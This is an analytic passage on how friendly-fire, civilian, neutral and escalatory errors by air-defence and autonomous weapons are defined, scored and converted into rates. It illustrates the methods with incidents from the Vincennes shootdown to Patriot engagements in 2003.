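Air-defence crews use "neutral" more loosely, for an aircraft or ship that seems neither to support nor to oppose their own side. They would normally give this label to an airliner on a scheduled route, even if it belongs to the enemy's national airline. A lawyer would call that enemy airliner civilian, but not neutral.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard.

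The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the recorded data that Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly. The airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code, but under the stress of the gunfight, members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and associated it with a code that military aircraft used. This failure would count in a reliability figure for the ship and crew together, but not in one for the radar alone.

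Flight 655 was neutral traffic in the looser sense. In the legal sense, it was a civilian aircraft of Iran, whose gunboats were exchanging fire with the Vincennes, and the US was officially neutral in the Iran-Iraq War. Some of the passengers came from countries outside both conflicts, such as India and the United Arab Emirates. A count based on the aircraft's nationality would record the shootdown only as an attack on civilians, while a count based on the screen label would also record it as an attack on a neutral. A claim that gives a rate for neutrals must specify which meaning it uses.

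Whichever heading the event is counted under, people learn quickly that an airliner is missing. Air traffic controllers lose contact, the airline knows who was on board, and a government demands an explanation. When the US shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, it first announced that it had hit an F-14, but acknowledged the same day that the aircraft was an airliner. Attacks on ships are somewhat harder to trace, because a crew may switch off the transponder that reports the ship's position, and the crew of a ship damaged at night may not know who fired. Shots that miss an airliner or a ship can remain unknown.

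The population at risk is unusually easy to count, since flight schedules and tracking services show roughly how many airliners pass a battery each day. But that number falls once fighting starts, because airlines avoid the war zone. The battery may therefore shoot down fewer airliners in the second month of a war than in the first, even if it has not become any better at recognizing them.

### Three ways to define an escalatory strike

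An escalatory strike is an engagement that widens or intensifies a conflict against the commander's intent. Fratricide and attacks on civilians or neutrals differ in who is hit, but a strike can escalate a war even if it hits an ordinary military target. A munition that crosses a border and destroys an enemy tank the commander had ordered forces not to attack may have identified the tank correctly.

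One possible definition uses a *target list*. Before the operation, officials list the objects and areas that would risk widening the war if attacked, such as nuclear forces, early-warning radars, government leaders, embassies and the territory of uninvolved countries. A failure occurs whenever the weapon engages something on the list without an order to do so. Testers can check this in a simulation or on a range, and they know the result as soon as the weapon commits to a target. The population at risk is the set of listed objects within the weapon's reach.

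A list can omit cases that nobody thought of beforehand, such as a visit by the enemy's president to a barracks that is otherwise an ordinary target. A list that is too long would count trivial border crossings the same as an attack on a missile silo.

Another definition depends on *authorisation*, and counts a strike as a failure if nobody with the authority to order it did so. Testers can establish this too, by comparing the weapon's launch log with the orders. The Department of Defense partly addresses such strikes when it asks for protection against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". That phrase covers a hacker who seizes control of a weapon, but hardly an accidental launch by the weapon's own crew.

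It is difficult to say what a commander has authorised an autonomous weapon to attack. An operator who activates a munition and lets it search for tanks has authorised attacks in general, but has not seen any particular tank. If activation authorises whatever the munition then attacks, no strike is unauthorised unless the weapon launches itself. It would be better to compare each attack with the limits in the order, such as its area, target type and time, and count any attack outside them as unauthorised.

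The definition of escalation closest to what people fear uses the *adversary's response*. A strike is escalatory if the other side reacts by widening or intensifying the fighting. A strike on an early-warning radar, for example, would matter much less if everyone could be sure the enemy would do nothing.

No weapon test can observe this event. In a test, the munition dives at a dummy radar in a desert, and no foreign government has to decide whether to retaliate. The probability of escalation has two factors:

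P(escalation) = P(strike) × P(response | strike).

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the chance of a response once the strike has happened. Testers can estimate the chance of the strike, but the chance of a response depends on the adversary's fears, its domestic politics and other recent events. Suppose a test shows that a munition attacks a listed object once in 10,000 engagements. If the adversary would respond to 5% of such attacks, the munition causes an escalation once in 200,000 engagements. If it would respond to 80%, the same munition causes one in every 12,500 engagements, which is 16 times as often.

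The natural substitute is a wargame in which experienced officials play the adversary. Wargames can show that a strike might alarm a government for reasons the designers had not considered. But the share of games that end in escalation measures how those players behave in a game where nobody dies. It would be reasonable to publish a wargame figure as an assumption next to the test result, but not to multiply the two and call the product a tested escalation rate.

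### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu, more than 100 km from the border. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Two days later India said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had led to an accidental firing. An inquiry found that three air force officers had departed from standard procedures, and India dismissed them that August. BrahMos is not an autonomous weapon, but an accidental launch into a nuclear-armed neighbour's territory is close to the escalation risk that people worry about with autonomous weapons.

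Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not fire back, so the accident was not escalatory by the response definition. It was clearly escalatory by the authorisation definition, because nobody had ordered the launch. If escalation is defined by a target list, the result depends on what the list includes. The accident counts if the list covers all Pakistani territory, but not if it covers only nuclear sites and command centres, because the missile crashed in the countryside.

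Pakistan's restraint in 2022 is weak evidence about the next accident. With one accidental strike and no retaliation, the upper bound on the probability of retaliation is 95%, at 95% confidence. Even if such accidents led to retaliation 19 times out of 20, there would still be a one in 20 chance of seeing none after a single strike. The next missile might also carry a warhead or arrive during a war.

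A claim that counts failures per engagement would also miss this accident. Nobody decided to use force, so the launch was not an engagement and would appear in neither the failure count nor the engagement count. India could truthfully report no failed engagements that day. A claim about escalation has to count unintended launches as well, and divide them by something other than engagements, such as the number of days on which live missiles were ready to fire.

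It can also take a long time to decide whether an adversary has responded. Iran did not strike back openly after the loss of Flight 655, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. By the response definition, the Vincennes incident seems not to have caused escalation. But when a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie that December, some people suspected Iranian revenge. A Scottish court eventually convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, but the suspicion about Iran persisted. Anyone recording a yes or no for escalation would have had to choose how long to wait and whose evidence to believe.

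Combining the list and authorisation definitions seems best for tests. Testers would count any attack on a listed object without a specific order, and any launch or attack outside the limits of the order. This would miss some strikes that provoke an enemy for unforeseen reasons. But the count would depend on what the weapon did, and two teams with the same logs and list should get the same number.

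### One strike under several headings

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 other people. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, which was actually a few hundred metres away.

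That July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that an officer had estimated the target agency's location from street addresses, a method unsuitable for aiming bombs. He said reviewers missed the mistake because their databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. The bombs hit the coordinates they had been given. China did not accept that the bombing was a mistake.

The victims were civilians, so the strike counts as civilian harm. China was not a party to the war, so the strike was also an attack on a neutral. Whether it was an escalation depends on how escalation is defined, as in the other two cases.

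| Case | Target list | No authorisation | Adversary's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Yes, if the list includes airliners | No, because the captain ordered the launch | Disputed |
| Chinese embassy, 1999 | Yes, if testers use the embassy's true address | No for the coordinates, yes for an embassy | No military response |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Depends on how much of Pakistan is on the list | Yes | No |

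China was not fighting anyone in Yugoslavia in 1999, so "adversary" describes it poorly. Its government suspended military contacts with the US, and crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing. If diplomatic retaliation counts as escalation, the last cell in that row changes from no to yes.

US forces had the embassy in Belgrade on a list of places not to attack, but at the wrong location. A tester who checked a weapon's choices against the same list that was loaded into the weapon would have found no error. Testers need independent information about what is at each location.

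Recording the bombing under every heading that fits makes each count complete, but the counts then add up to more than the number of erroneous engagements. This one attack would count as one civilian event, one neutral event and one escalatory event, so a reader who added the columns would find three failures. The simplest solution is to record one erroneous engagement and attach labels to it, so that readers can count either all such engagements or only those with a given label, such as "neutral".

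### Separate rates or one weighted score

Someone who has to choose between two weapons may want one number for each. The usual way to get it is to give each type of error a weight for how bad it is, multiply each rate by its weight and add up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + *w*₄*r*₄,

where each *r* is the rate of one type of error, each *w* is its weight and a lower *S* is better. To avoid counting the same strike twice, each error must go under one heading only, for example the most heavily weighted one that fits.

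Here are invented results for two munitions, in errors per 100,000 engagements. "Escalatory" means an attack on a listed object.

| Type of error | Weight | Munition A | Munition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Civilian | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Neutral | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Escalatory | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| **Unweighted total** | | **30** | **14** |
| **Weighted score** | | **32** | **64** |

Munition B makes fewer than half as many errors as A and is better in three of the four rows. But its single escalatory error adds 50 points, so its weighted score is twice as bad as A's. The ranking depends on the weight *w* of that error. B scores 14 + *w* and A scores 32, so B is better only if *w* is below 18.

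The argument for a weighted score is that choosing between A and B already implies weights. An official who buys B has in effect decided that one escalatory strike is less than 18 times as bad as one attack on a friendly or civilian vehicle. Writing the weights down lets other people object to them. Existing rules also contain such judgements, such as the military's safety standard, which puts one death and a $10 million loss of equipment in the same severity class.

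The argument against weighting the four events is that the weights are political and moral judgements, on which the people affected would disagree. A commander may give the most weight to friendly losses, because soldiers who fear their own air defences fly and fight worse. The people who live in the area are unlikely to agree that their lives should count for less. A neutral government might care mostly about its own ships. A manufacturer could also wait for the results and then propose the weights that favour its product.

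The score is also much less certain than it looks, because the heaviest weights usually go to the rarest errors, which have the least data. Suppose the table comes from 100,000 actual trials of each munition. Munition A made no escalatory error, but the 95% upper bound on its rate is still about 3 per 100,000. With a weight of 50, errors at that rate could add 150 points to A's score of 32. Without its one escalatory error, B would have scored 14, well below A's 32. The ranking depends on one event in 200,000 trials, and a real weapon test programme is unlikely to run nearly that many.

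Combat data would also be skewed because people notice some types of error more often than others. If an army learns of nearly all its fratricides but only a quarter of its attacks on civilians, weighting each known case at 1 would in practice give civilians about a quarter of the weight of soldiers. The army could correct this by multiplying the civilian count by four, but only if it knew what share it was missing, which it usually does not.

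It therefore seems best to publish the four rates separately, each with its own upper bound, and to treat any weighted score as an extra. Anyone who calculates one should set the weights before the test and report the weight at which the ranking reverses, here 18. A reader can then disagree with the chosen weight of 50 and still use the result. No weights are needed when one weapon is better on all four rates. Even then, the comparison is fair only if both sets of testers counted the same things as errors.

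## How incidents are counted and who decides

Two armies can use the same battery and the same definition of an erroneous engagement, yet report very different numbers of errors because their *counting rules* differ. A counting rule determines when an incident is recorded as a failure, how many failures it counts as, and whether it is attributed to the weapon, the operator or something else.

Suppose 40 of the 2,000 engagements made by a type of battery are erroneous. The army notices 20 of them and investigates 10. Its investigators group the 10 into 6 incidents, because some happened within minutes of each other, and attribute 4 of the 6 to crew mistakes. That leaves 2 failures in 2,000 engagements, or 0.1%, when the true rate is 2%. This can happen without anyone lying, and each step could be reasonable on its own.

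### Whether anyone notices and investigates

A lost aircraft nearly always gets into the record, but a near miss may not. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, then fired at a second one and missed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet and shook it. Its aircrew therefore knew what had happened. The ship's crew also targeted a third fighter but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' report on the Navy's investigation. With no missile for that jet's aircrew to see, the third mistake could easily have stayed unknown if the Navy had not investigated.

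Civilian deaths are easy to miss. In the air war against Islamic State in Iraq, the US-led coalition mostly assessed the reports of civilian deaths that reached it, using its own strike records and video. Two reporters, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, visited strike sites in northern Iraq and interviewed survivors and neighbours. In a 2017 article for the New York Times Magazine, they concluded that a far larger share of strikes had killed civilians than the coalition acknowledged.

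The coalition's method could miss deaths that did not show on video and that nobody reported. People who visit a site months later may be unable to tell whose bomb hit it or whether a dead man was a fighter, and the places they can reach may not be typical of the whole war.

Such counts are also comparable only if they measure the same thing. If 50 strikes out of 1,000 each kill four civilians and the rest kill none, an analyst could correctly report either one civilian death for every five strikes or that one strike in 20 killed civilians. Two sides with identical records would appear to disagree if one published deaths per strike and the other published the share of strikes that killed civilians.

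Investigators also need a rule for cases they cannot settle. Suppose an army receives 100 reports of attacks on civilians, confirms 10, disproves 20 and finds too little evidence about the other 70. If it publishes only the 10, it treats every unsettled case as if no attack had happened. The true number of attacks could be anywhere from 10 to 80, and readers can work this out only if the army publishes all three numbers.

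### One event or several

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) dates the Gettysburg incident to 22 December 2024. In Zulu time (UTC), the crew fired between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. on 21 December, so even the date depends on the time zone used.

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. Hours earlier, the group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. Link 16, the radio network the ships and jets use to share their positions, had been down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing on and off for weeks, and the people on watch did not know it was not working. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

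The ship's crew mistook a fighter returning to the carrier for a Houthi cruise missile and fired at it. The fighter's two crew members saw the ship's missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the ship's crew fired at a second jet. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

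The Navy lost one aircraft, but the crew made two erroneous engagements, firing at two jets about a minute apart. Someone could reasonably count only one mistake, the belief that every friendly aircraft had landed, because both shots followed from it.

The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 is hard to count. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the episode suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles and hit all three jets, according to *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) from the Romanian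 broadcaster Antena 3. Reuters could not verify this, according to the Greek news site Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. All six crew members survived.

If the Journal's account is right, the number of engagements depends on what the pilot was thinking. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. The pilot made one erroneous engagement that destroyed three aircraft if he then attacked them as one formation, but three erroneous engagements if he decided on each jet separately.

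| What people count | Gettysburg, 2024 | Kuwait, 2026 (as reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost | 1 | 3 |
| Missiles fired | 2 | 3 |
| Engagements | 2 | 1 or 3 |
| Episodes | 1 | 1 |

The Kuwait incident is three times as bad as the Gettysburg incident if scorers count aircraft lost, but no worse if they count episodes. The Gettysburg incident may be twice as bad if they count engagements. People decided to fire in both cases, so neither belongs in the record of an autonomous weapon, but scorers would face the same choice of what to count if software had fired.

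The count also depends on who keeps the record. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data list all three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. A Kuwaiti list of erroneous engagements might have only one entry for the same morning. An error rate for American air defences would leave the incident out, even though the Americans lost three jets.

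Some test programmes count a repeated failure only the first time it occurs. The *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022), from the Navy's operational test organization, OPTEVFOR, quotes such a requirement from a real programme. Under that rule, the second shot from the Gettysburg would not count, and neither would the second and third F-15E. The rule makes sense for a display that freezes ten times in an afternoon, because one repair will fix it, but much less sense for a weapon that fires at friendly aircraft, because each repetition could kill another crew. Where a programme has such a rule, Navy testers also count failures without it and treat that count as the critical one.

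How errors are grouped also affects the statistics. Suppose a battery fights on 100 nights, with three engagements each night, and on one night it fires at three friendly jets because its software holds out-of-date codes. That is three errors in 300 engagements, or 1%. If testers treat every engagement as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 2.6%. But the three errors had one cause, so it would be more accurate to count one bad night in 100, which gives an upper bound of about 4.7%. If out-of-date codes always cause errors in all three of a night's engagements, the bound per engagement is also about 4.7%.

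Testers who group errors should also group engagements. Otherwise, counting three errors in 300 engagements as one incident lowers the reported rate from the observed 1% to about 0.3%.

### How test programmes charge a failure

US test programmes usually set the scoring rules in a document called the failure definition and scoring criteria. The US Army Developmental Test Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 1-1-030 RAM-D and ILS Analysis* (2008) tells testers to check that this document defines the possible failures completely and precisely, and to ask for clarification if it does not. During the test, testers write a report on each incident that gives the circumstances, the operating time so far and, if known, the cause.

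In the Navy, a scoring board then decides whether a breakdown counts as an *operational mission failure*, meaning that it stopped the system from doing something essential to its mission. Some older military specifications instead use a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the crew could fix the fault within five minutes with what they had. If they could, the fault doesn't count as a failure. Cases that remain doubtful go to a scoring conference of the user, the developer and the tester. Some specifications also let the conference remove a failure later and publish an adjusted figure if its members agree that a modification has fixed the problem.

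*Chargeability* refers to who or what is blamed for an incident. Under the Army procedure, scorers assign the main cause of each incident to one element, such as hardware, software, the crew, maintenance staff, training or the technical manuals. In developmental tests, which take place while engineers are still working on the design, typically only incidents charged to the contractor's hardware or software count against the reliability requirement. Testers report the others for information.

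In the procedure's own example, test item A1 has one operational mission failure charged to maintenance staff and none charged to hardware. That failure would normally not count against the requirement, so A1 would be scored as having no mission failures.

This convention exists largely because the figures are used to judge contractors. SaRS's *Data Classification*, a chapter of a British manual, describes chargeability as mainly a matter of which failures the contractor is responsible for. *MIL-S-62469(AT)*, a specification for trailers that carry Patriot missiles, treats failures caused by poor workmanship as chargeable. It also charges failures that happen during maintenance, unless the maintenance caused them. It would be unfair to penalize a trailer's maker because a soldier damaged it with the wrong tool.

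The same convention can hide problems that the user cares about. In OPTEVFOR's example, an operator follows an incomplete checklist and damages an engine by exceeding its limits. The engine failure does not count against reliability, because the engine was not designed to run that way. Testers may still report the checklist as a deficiency, but anyone reading only the reliability figure will not learn about it.

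How testers count software problems matters even more for weapons that choose their own targets. Navy testers distinguish between software that stops working and software that does the wrong thing. If a missile falls into the sea because its navigation program freezes, they record a software fault, which counts against reliability. If it falls into the sea because a programmer mistakenly told it to stop guiding itself after ten seconds, they record no fault, since the software ran as written. They treat that miss as a problem of *effectiveness*, which they evaluate separately.

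By the same logic, if a battery's software mistakes a friendly jet for a missile but keeps running, no software fault has occurred. Even if the battery repeatedly shot down friendly jets because of such errors, its reliability in this narrow sense would not fall. The errors should appear under effectiveness, so a buyer who wants to know how often the battery attacks the wrong aircraft cannot rely on a figure labelled "reliability".

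Differences in scoring also make it risky to combine data from different tests. An operational test uses ordinary troops under realistic conditions, so testers want to learn about the troops' mistakes too. *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), requires programmes that use developmental test data in an operational evaluation to score failures in both kinds of test by the same methods. Otherwise, a battery could appear less reliable in the operational test merely because scorers had started to count crew mistakes.

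### Excluding operator error from an autonomous weapon's figure

It is unclear to whom or what the Gettysburg shootdown should be attributed. The investigators held the ship's captain responsible and called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy relieved him the following month. The investigators also said that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command lists a lack of joint training, too little support for the captain from others aboard, and poor cohesion across the carrier group. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

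But the equipment was faulty too. According to TWZ, a Navy officer told reporters that the software problem with identifying friendly aircraft existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system. A scorer could charge the shootdown to the captain, the identification software, the Link 16 network or the officers who planned the night's air defence. If the rules allow only one main cause and the scorer picks the captain, the shootdown does not count as an equipment failure, even though the Navy thought the equipment needed expensive repairs.

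Excluding operator error also makes it hard to compare manual and autonomous weapons. Suppose the battery makes 10 erroneous engagements per 1,000 in manual mode, and scorers attribute 8 to the crew and 2 to the equipment. Its official rate is 0.2%. In automatic mode it makes 6 per 1,000, but no crew member decided to fire, so scorers attribute all 6 to the equipment and the official rate is 0.6%. The official rate is three times as high in automatic mode, even though the battery makes fewer erroneous engagements.

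The rule can also make an autonomous weapon look much more reliable than it is. If scorers record an operator error every time the crew fails to stop a launch, they can exclude all 6 attacks in automatic mode, and the battery will have a perfect record no matter how often it fires at friendly aircraft. They could similarly attribute the munition's attack on the relief agency's truck to the officer who supplied the pictures.

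The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recognizes that removing human control shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It would be odd to accept this and still let the designer exclude every failure that an alert user might have prevented. The exclusion would also leave out many failures, because human error is the leading cause of the department's mishaps, according to its *DoD HFACS Handbook*. The handbook, a guide to classifying the human causes of accidents, is meant to help investigators connect individual mistakes with weaknesses in the organization behind them.

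It seems best to count every erroneous engagement first and then list all its contributing causes. The total would not depend on who is blamed, and a manufacturer could still publish the share of errors that better equipment would have prevented. For the Gettysburg, the count would be two erroneous engagements, and the causes listed for each would include the captain's decision, the identification system and the lack of training.

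### Who scored the Patriots in 1991

The choice of scorers mattered a great deal in the dispute over the Patriot air-defence system, which American crews used against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. During the war, officials claimed that Patriots had destroyed every Scud they engaged. The official figure later fell to 96%, then 80%, 70% and 52%, according to *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the House Committee on Governmental Operations' summary of its 1992 inquiry. The Army had high confidence in only 25%.

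Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, give the last official figure as 59% rather than the committee's 52%. The 52% is for Scuds destroyed, but the 59% may be for Scuds hit. The Army told the committee that Patriots had hit, though not necessarily destroyed, 40% of the Scuds they engaged in Israel and 70% in Saudi Arabia. With about 16 engagements in Israel and 28 in Saudi Arabia, that makes 59% overall.

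Nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices evaluated the Patriots for the Army, together with staff from Raytheon, the main contractor. The Army paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis. The evaluators knew the system well, but their organizations would benefit from a high score.

The evidence for Patriot kills was also poor. The Patriot's computer reported a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the point where the target should have been. According to the Army, the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to destroy a warhead, and the computer would still record a probable kill. The Army also credited Patriots with destroying warheads when nobody found damage on the ground. Some units had not looked for damage, and the one engineer who investigated in Saudi Arabia arrived days or weeks after each impact, often after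 people had filled in the craters.

Some Scuds that nobody had fired at also broke up in flight, and their warheads were duds or burned only partly. If a Patriot had been nearby, the Army would have treated the same signs as evidence of a hit. Without comparing the Scuds that Patriots had engaged with those they had not, the Army could not tell how many of the warheads it counted as hits would have failed anyway.

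The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, later examined the Army's high-confidence cases, about 11 of some 44 engagements. It found strong evidence of a hit, such as holes in a recovered warhead or radar data showing debris after the interceptor exploded, in only about four. That is about 9% of the 44 engagements, the same share for which the House committee thought there was a strong case. Patriots may also have hit some of the other targets, since a hit does not always leave strong evidence.

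The Patriot's defenders had serious arguments. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, told the committee that a Scud's explosives would flatten most houses, so the lack of widespread devastation in populated areas meant that something had stopped the warheads from exploding. The Army argued that it had collected the best data it could, because "it was a war, not a test range". It called the Patriot an operational success but admitted to lacking scientific proof.

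The most detailed challenge came from two MIT scientists, Theodore Postol and George Lewis, who studied television footage of the engagements. Postol testified that in roughly 25 attempts to intercept a Scud, all but two to four interceptors missed by hundreds of metres. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified on the other side, replied that a Scud travels about 35 metres between video frames, so a hit will look like a late explosion behind the target.

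Zimmerman's point explains an apparent miss of one frame's travel, but not a miss of several times that distance. Postol and Lewis allowed for the movement between frames and counted an interceptor as a clear miss only if its fireball was too far from the Scud for that movement to matter. Sullivan and colleagues, who had served on an American Physical Society panel examining the dispute, found the objections to the video analysis largely unconvincing. But the videos covered only about two thirds of the engagements, and the panel could not see the Army's classified scores for individual Scuds. Israeli officials who studied the engagements over Israel credited the Patriot with very few successes, perhaps only one.

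Another problem was the unit of counting. American crews fired 158 Patriots, at least 45% of them (71 missiles) at debris or false targets. Sullivan and colleagues explain that an "engagement" in the official statistics covered every interceptor fired at one Scud. A missile fired at a false target with no Scud present therefore belonged to no engagement, so readers could not tell from a success rate per engagement how often this happened. These firings are relevant even though debris is not a friendly, civilian or neutral object, because an autonomous weapon that fires at things that are not missiles may at some point fire at an aircraft.

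Independent scorers would have had no conflict of interest, but they would still have lacked data. Patriot units did not routinely run recorders during the war, apparently for fear that they might cause malfunctions. Operators could print some tracking data by pressing a button, but seldom did. Scorers therefore had no continuous record of what the radar had tracked or where each interceptor had gone, and eight years after the war the two sides' scores still contradicted each other.

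## Engagements, sorties, hours and detections as exposure units

Once scorers have agreed on the number of erroneous engagements, they divide it by the weapon's exposure, usually measured in engagements, sorties, operating hours or detections. A commander, a pilot, a deployment planner and a programmer would each prefer a different unit because they want to know different things about the weapon.

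### What each unit measures

A rate per engagement suits the commander who must decide whether to let the battery fire, because it estimates how likely the target is to be the wrong one if the battery fires. Officials and critics also used this unit when they argued about the Patriot's success in 1991.

A failure rate per engagement leaves out everything that happens while the weapon holds its fire. Suppose two batteries guard similar airspace and each fires at a friendly jet once in 100 engagements, but one battery engages ten times as often. Their rates per engagement are equal, but the busier battery will fire at ten times as many friendly jets in the same period.

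It can also be unclear what counts as an engagement. In January 1991, Patriot units in the Gulf reacted to false targets two days before the first real missile attack on their area. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* mentions an Army document that recorded an intercepted Scud for that day. Such an entry adds one engagement and one success to the record, even though there was no missile.

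A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. A rate per sortie suits a pilot who wants to know how dangerous the next flight is, and air forces have long expressed their combat losses this way. For the air-defence battery, the relevant sorties are those of the friendly aircraft it might shoot down, while for the loitering munition they are its own flights. If operators launch 100 munitions, of which 40 find no target and 60 attack something, and three of those 60 hit the wrong vehicle, the error rate is 3% per flight but 5% per engagement. A munition that was worse at finding tanks could look safer per flight because it attacked less often.

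Rates per friendly sortie also average over flights with very different risks. A jet that lands beside a battery every evening runs a risk that a tanker aircraft 300 km away does not.

An operating hour is one hour in which one weapon is switched on and able to engage. Planners can use this unit to estimate how many errors to expect if a battery stands guard for six months. Operating hours are easy to record because they don't require any record of what flew past. But an hour with no aircraft in view counts as much as an hour with 50.

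Counting errors per hour also makes weapons that spend most of their time waiting look safer than weapons that search for targets. If each of the 100 munitions circled for half an hour, they made three errors in 50 hours, or one every 17 hours. The battery that hit one friendly aircraft in a year on guard made one error in 8,760 hours, so by this measure it looks about 500 times as safe. Per engagement, the battery did worse than the munitions, with one error in 12, or 8%.

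Developers of classification software use detections, the objects that sensors pass to the software, to measure how often it misclassifies them. For erroneous engagements, they should divide by detections of non-targets only, because an attack on an intended target does not count as an erroneous engagement. In the invented results for different firing thresholds, the battery set at 0.5 attacked six of 900 non-targets, or 0.67%. Those six errors were nearly 6% of its 103 engagements.

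A rate per detection leaves out whatever happens after classification, such as a crew member rejecting the software's answer or the launchers being switched off. The rate also depends on how testers count detections. If a radar reports the same airliner every ten seconds for ten minutes, testers could count 60 detections, or only one if they first join the reports into a single track. A manufacturer who counts 60 detections but only one mistake gets a rate 60 times lower than one who counts a single detection and a single mistake.

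### The Patriot record in Iraq in 2003

The Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is useful for comparing the units because enough numbers are public to calculate a rough rate in each. The numbers come mainly from a short public summary of a classified inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and fired at two coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew. The coalition had about 60 fire units, or batteries, and its aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

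No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Any aircraft a Patriot crew fired at was therefore a non-target.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both men aboard. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the jet's identification transponder had failed and that the battery's crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". The battery had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but they could defend themselves against such missiles.

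The second loss came in early April. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

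These two erroneous engagements give four very different rates.

| Exposure unit | Number in the war | Erroneous engagements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 9 + 2 = 11 | 18%, or 1 in 5.5 | 2% to 52% |
| Sortie by a friendly aircraft | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| Fire-unit hour | 60 × 30 × 24 = 43,200 | 1 in 21,600 | 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 6,000 |
| Observation of a friendly aircraft | 60 × 41,000 = 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 340,000 |

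Unlike the upper bounds used so far, these intervals have a limit at each end, and each limit allows a 2.5% chance of being wrong. They are wide because they are based on only two events. They also assume that the trials were independent, which may not be true.

### How far to trust the four rates

The rate per engagement needs the fewest assumptions. Hawley gives the same rate of two errors in 11 engagements, although he describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements. The Defense Science Board reports that the crews fired at ten objects classified as ballistic missiles, one of which was the F/A-18, and at one object classified as an anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado. The error rate is therefore one in ten for the first class and one in one for the second.

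The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reports a different result per engagement, nine intercepts in nine attempts. It mentions the two aircraft further down but does not include them in the nine. Counting only missile engagements gives no failures, while counting all engagements from the same month gives an 18% error rate. The missile result is also weak evidence of reliability, because nine successes in nine attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%.

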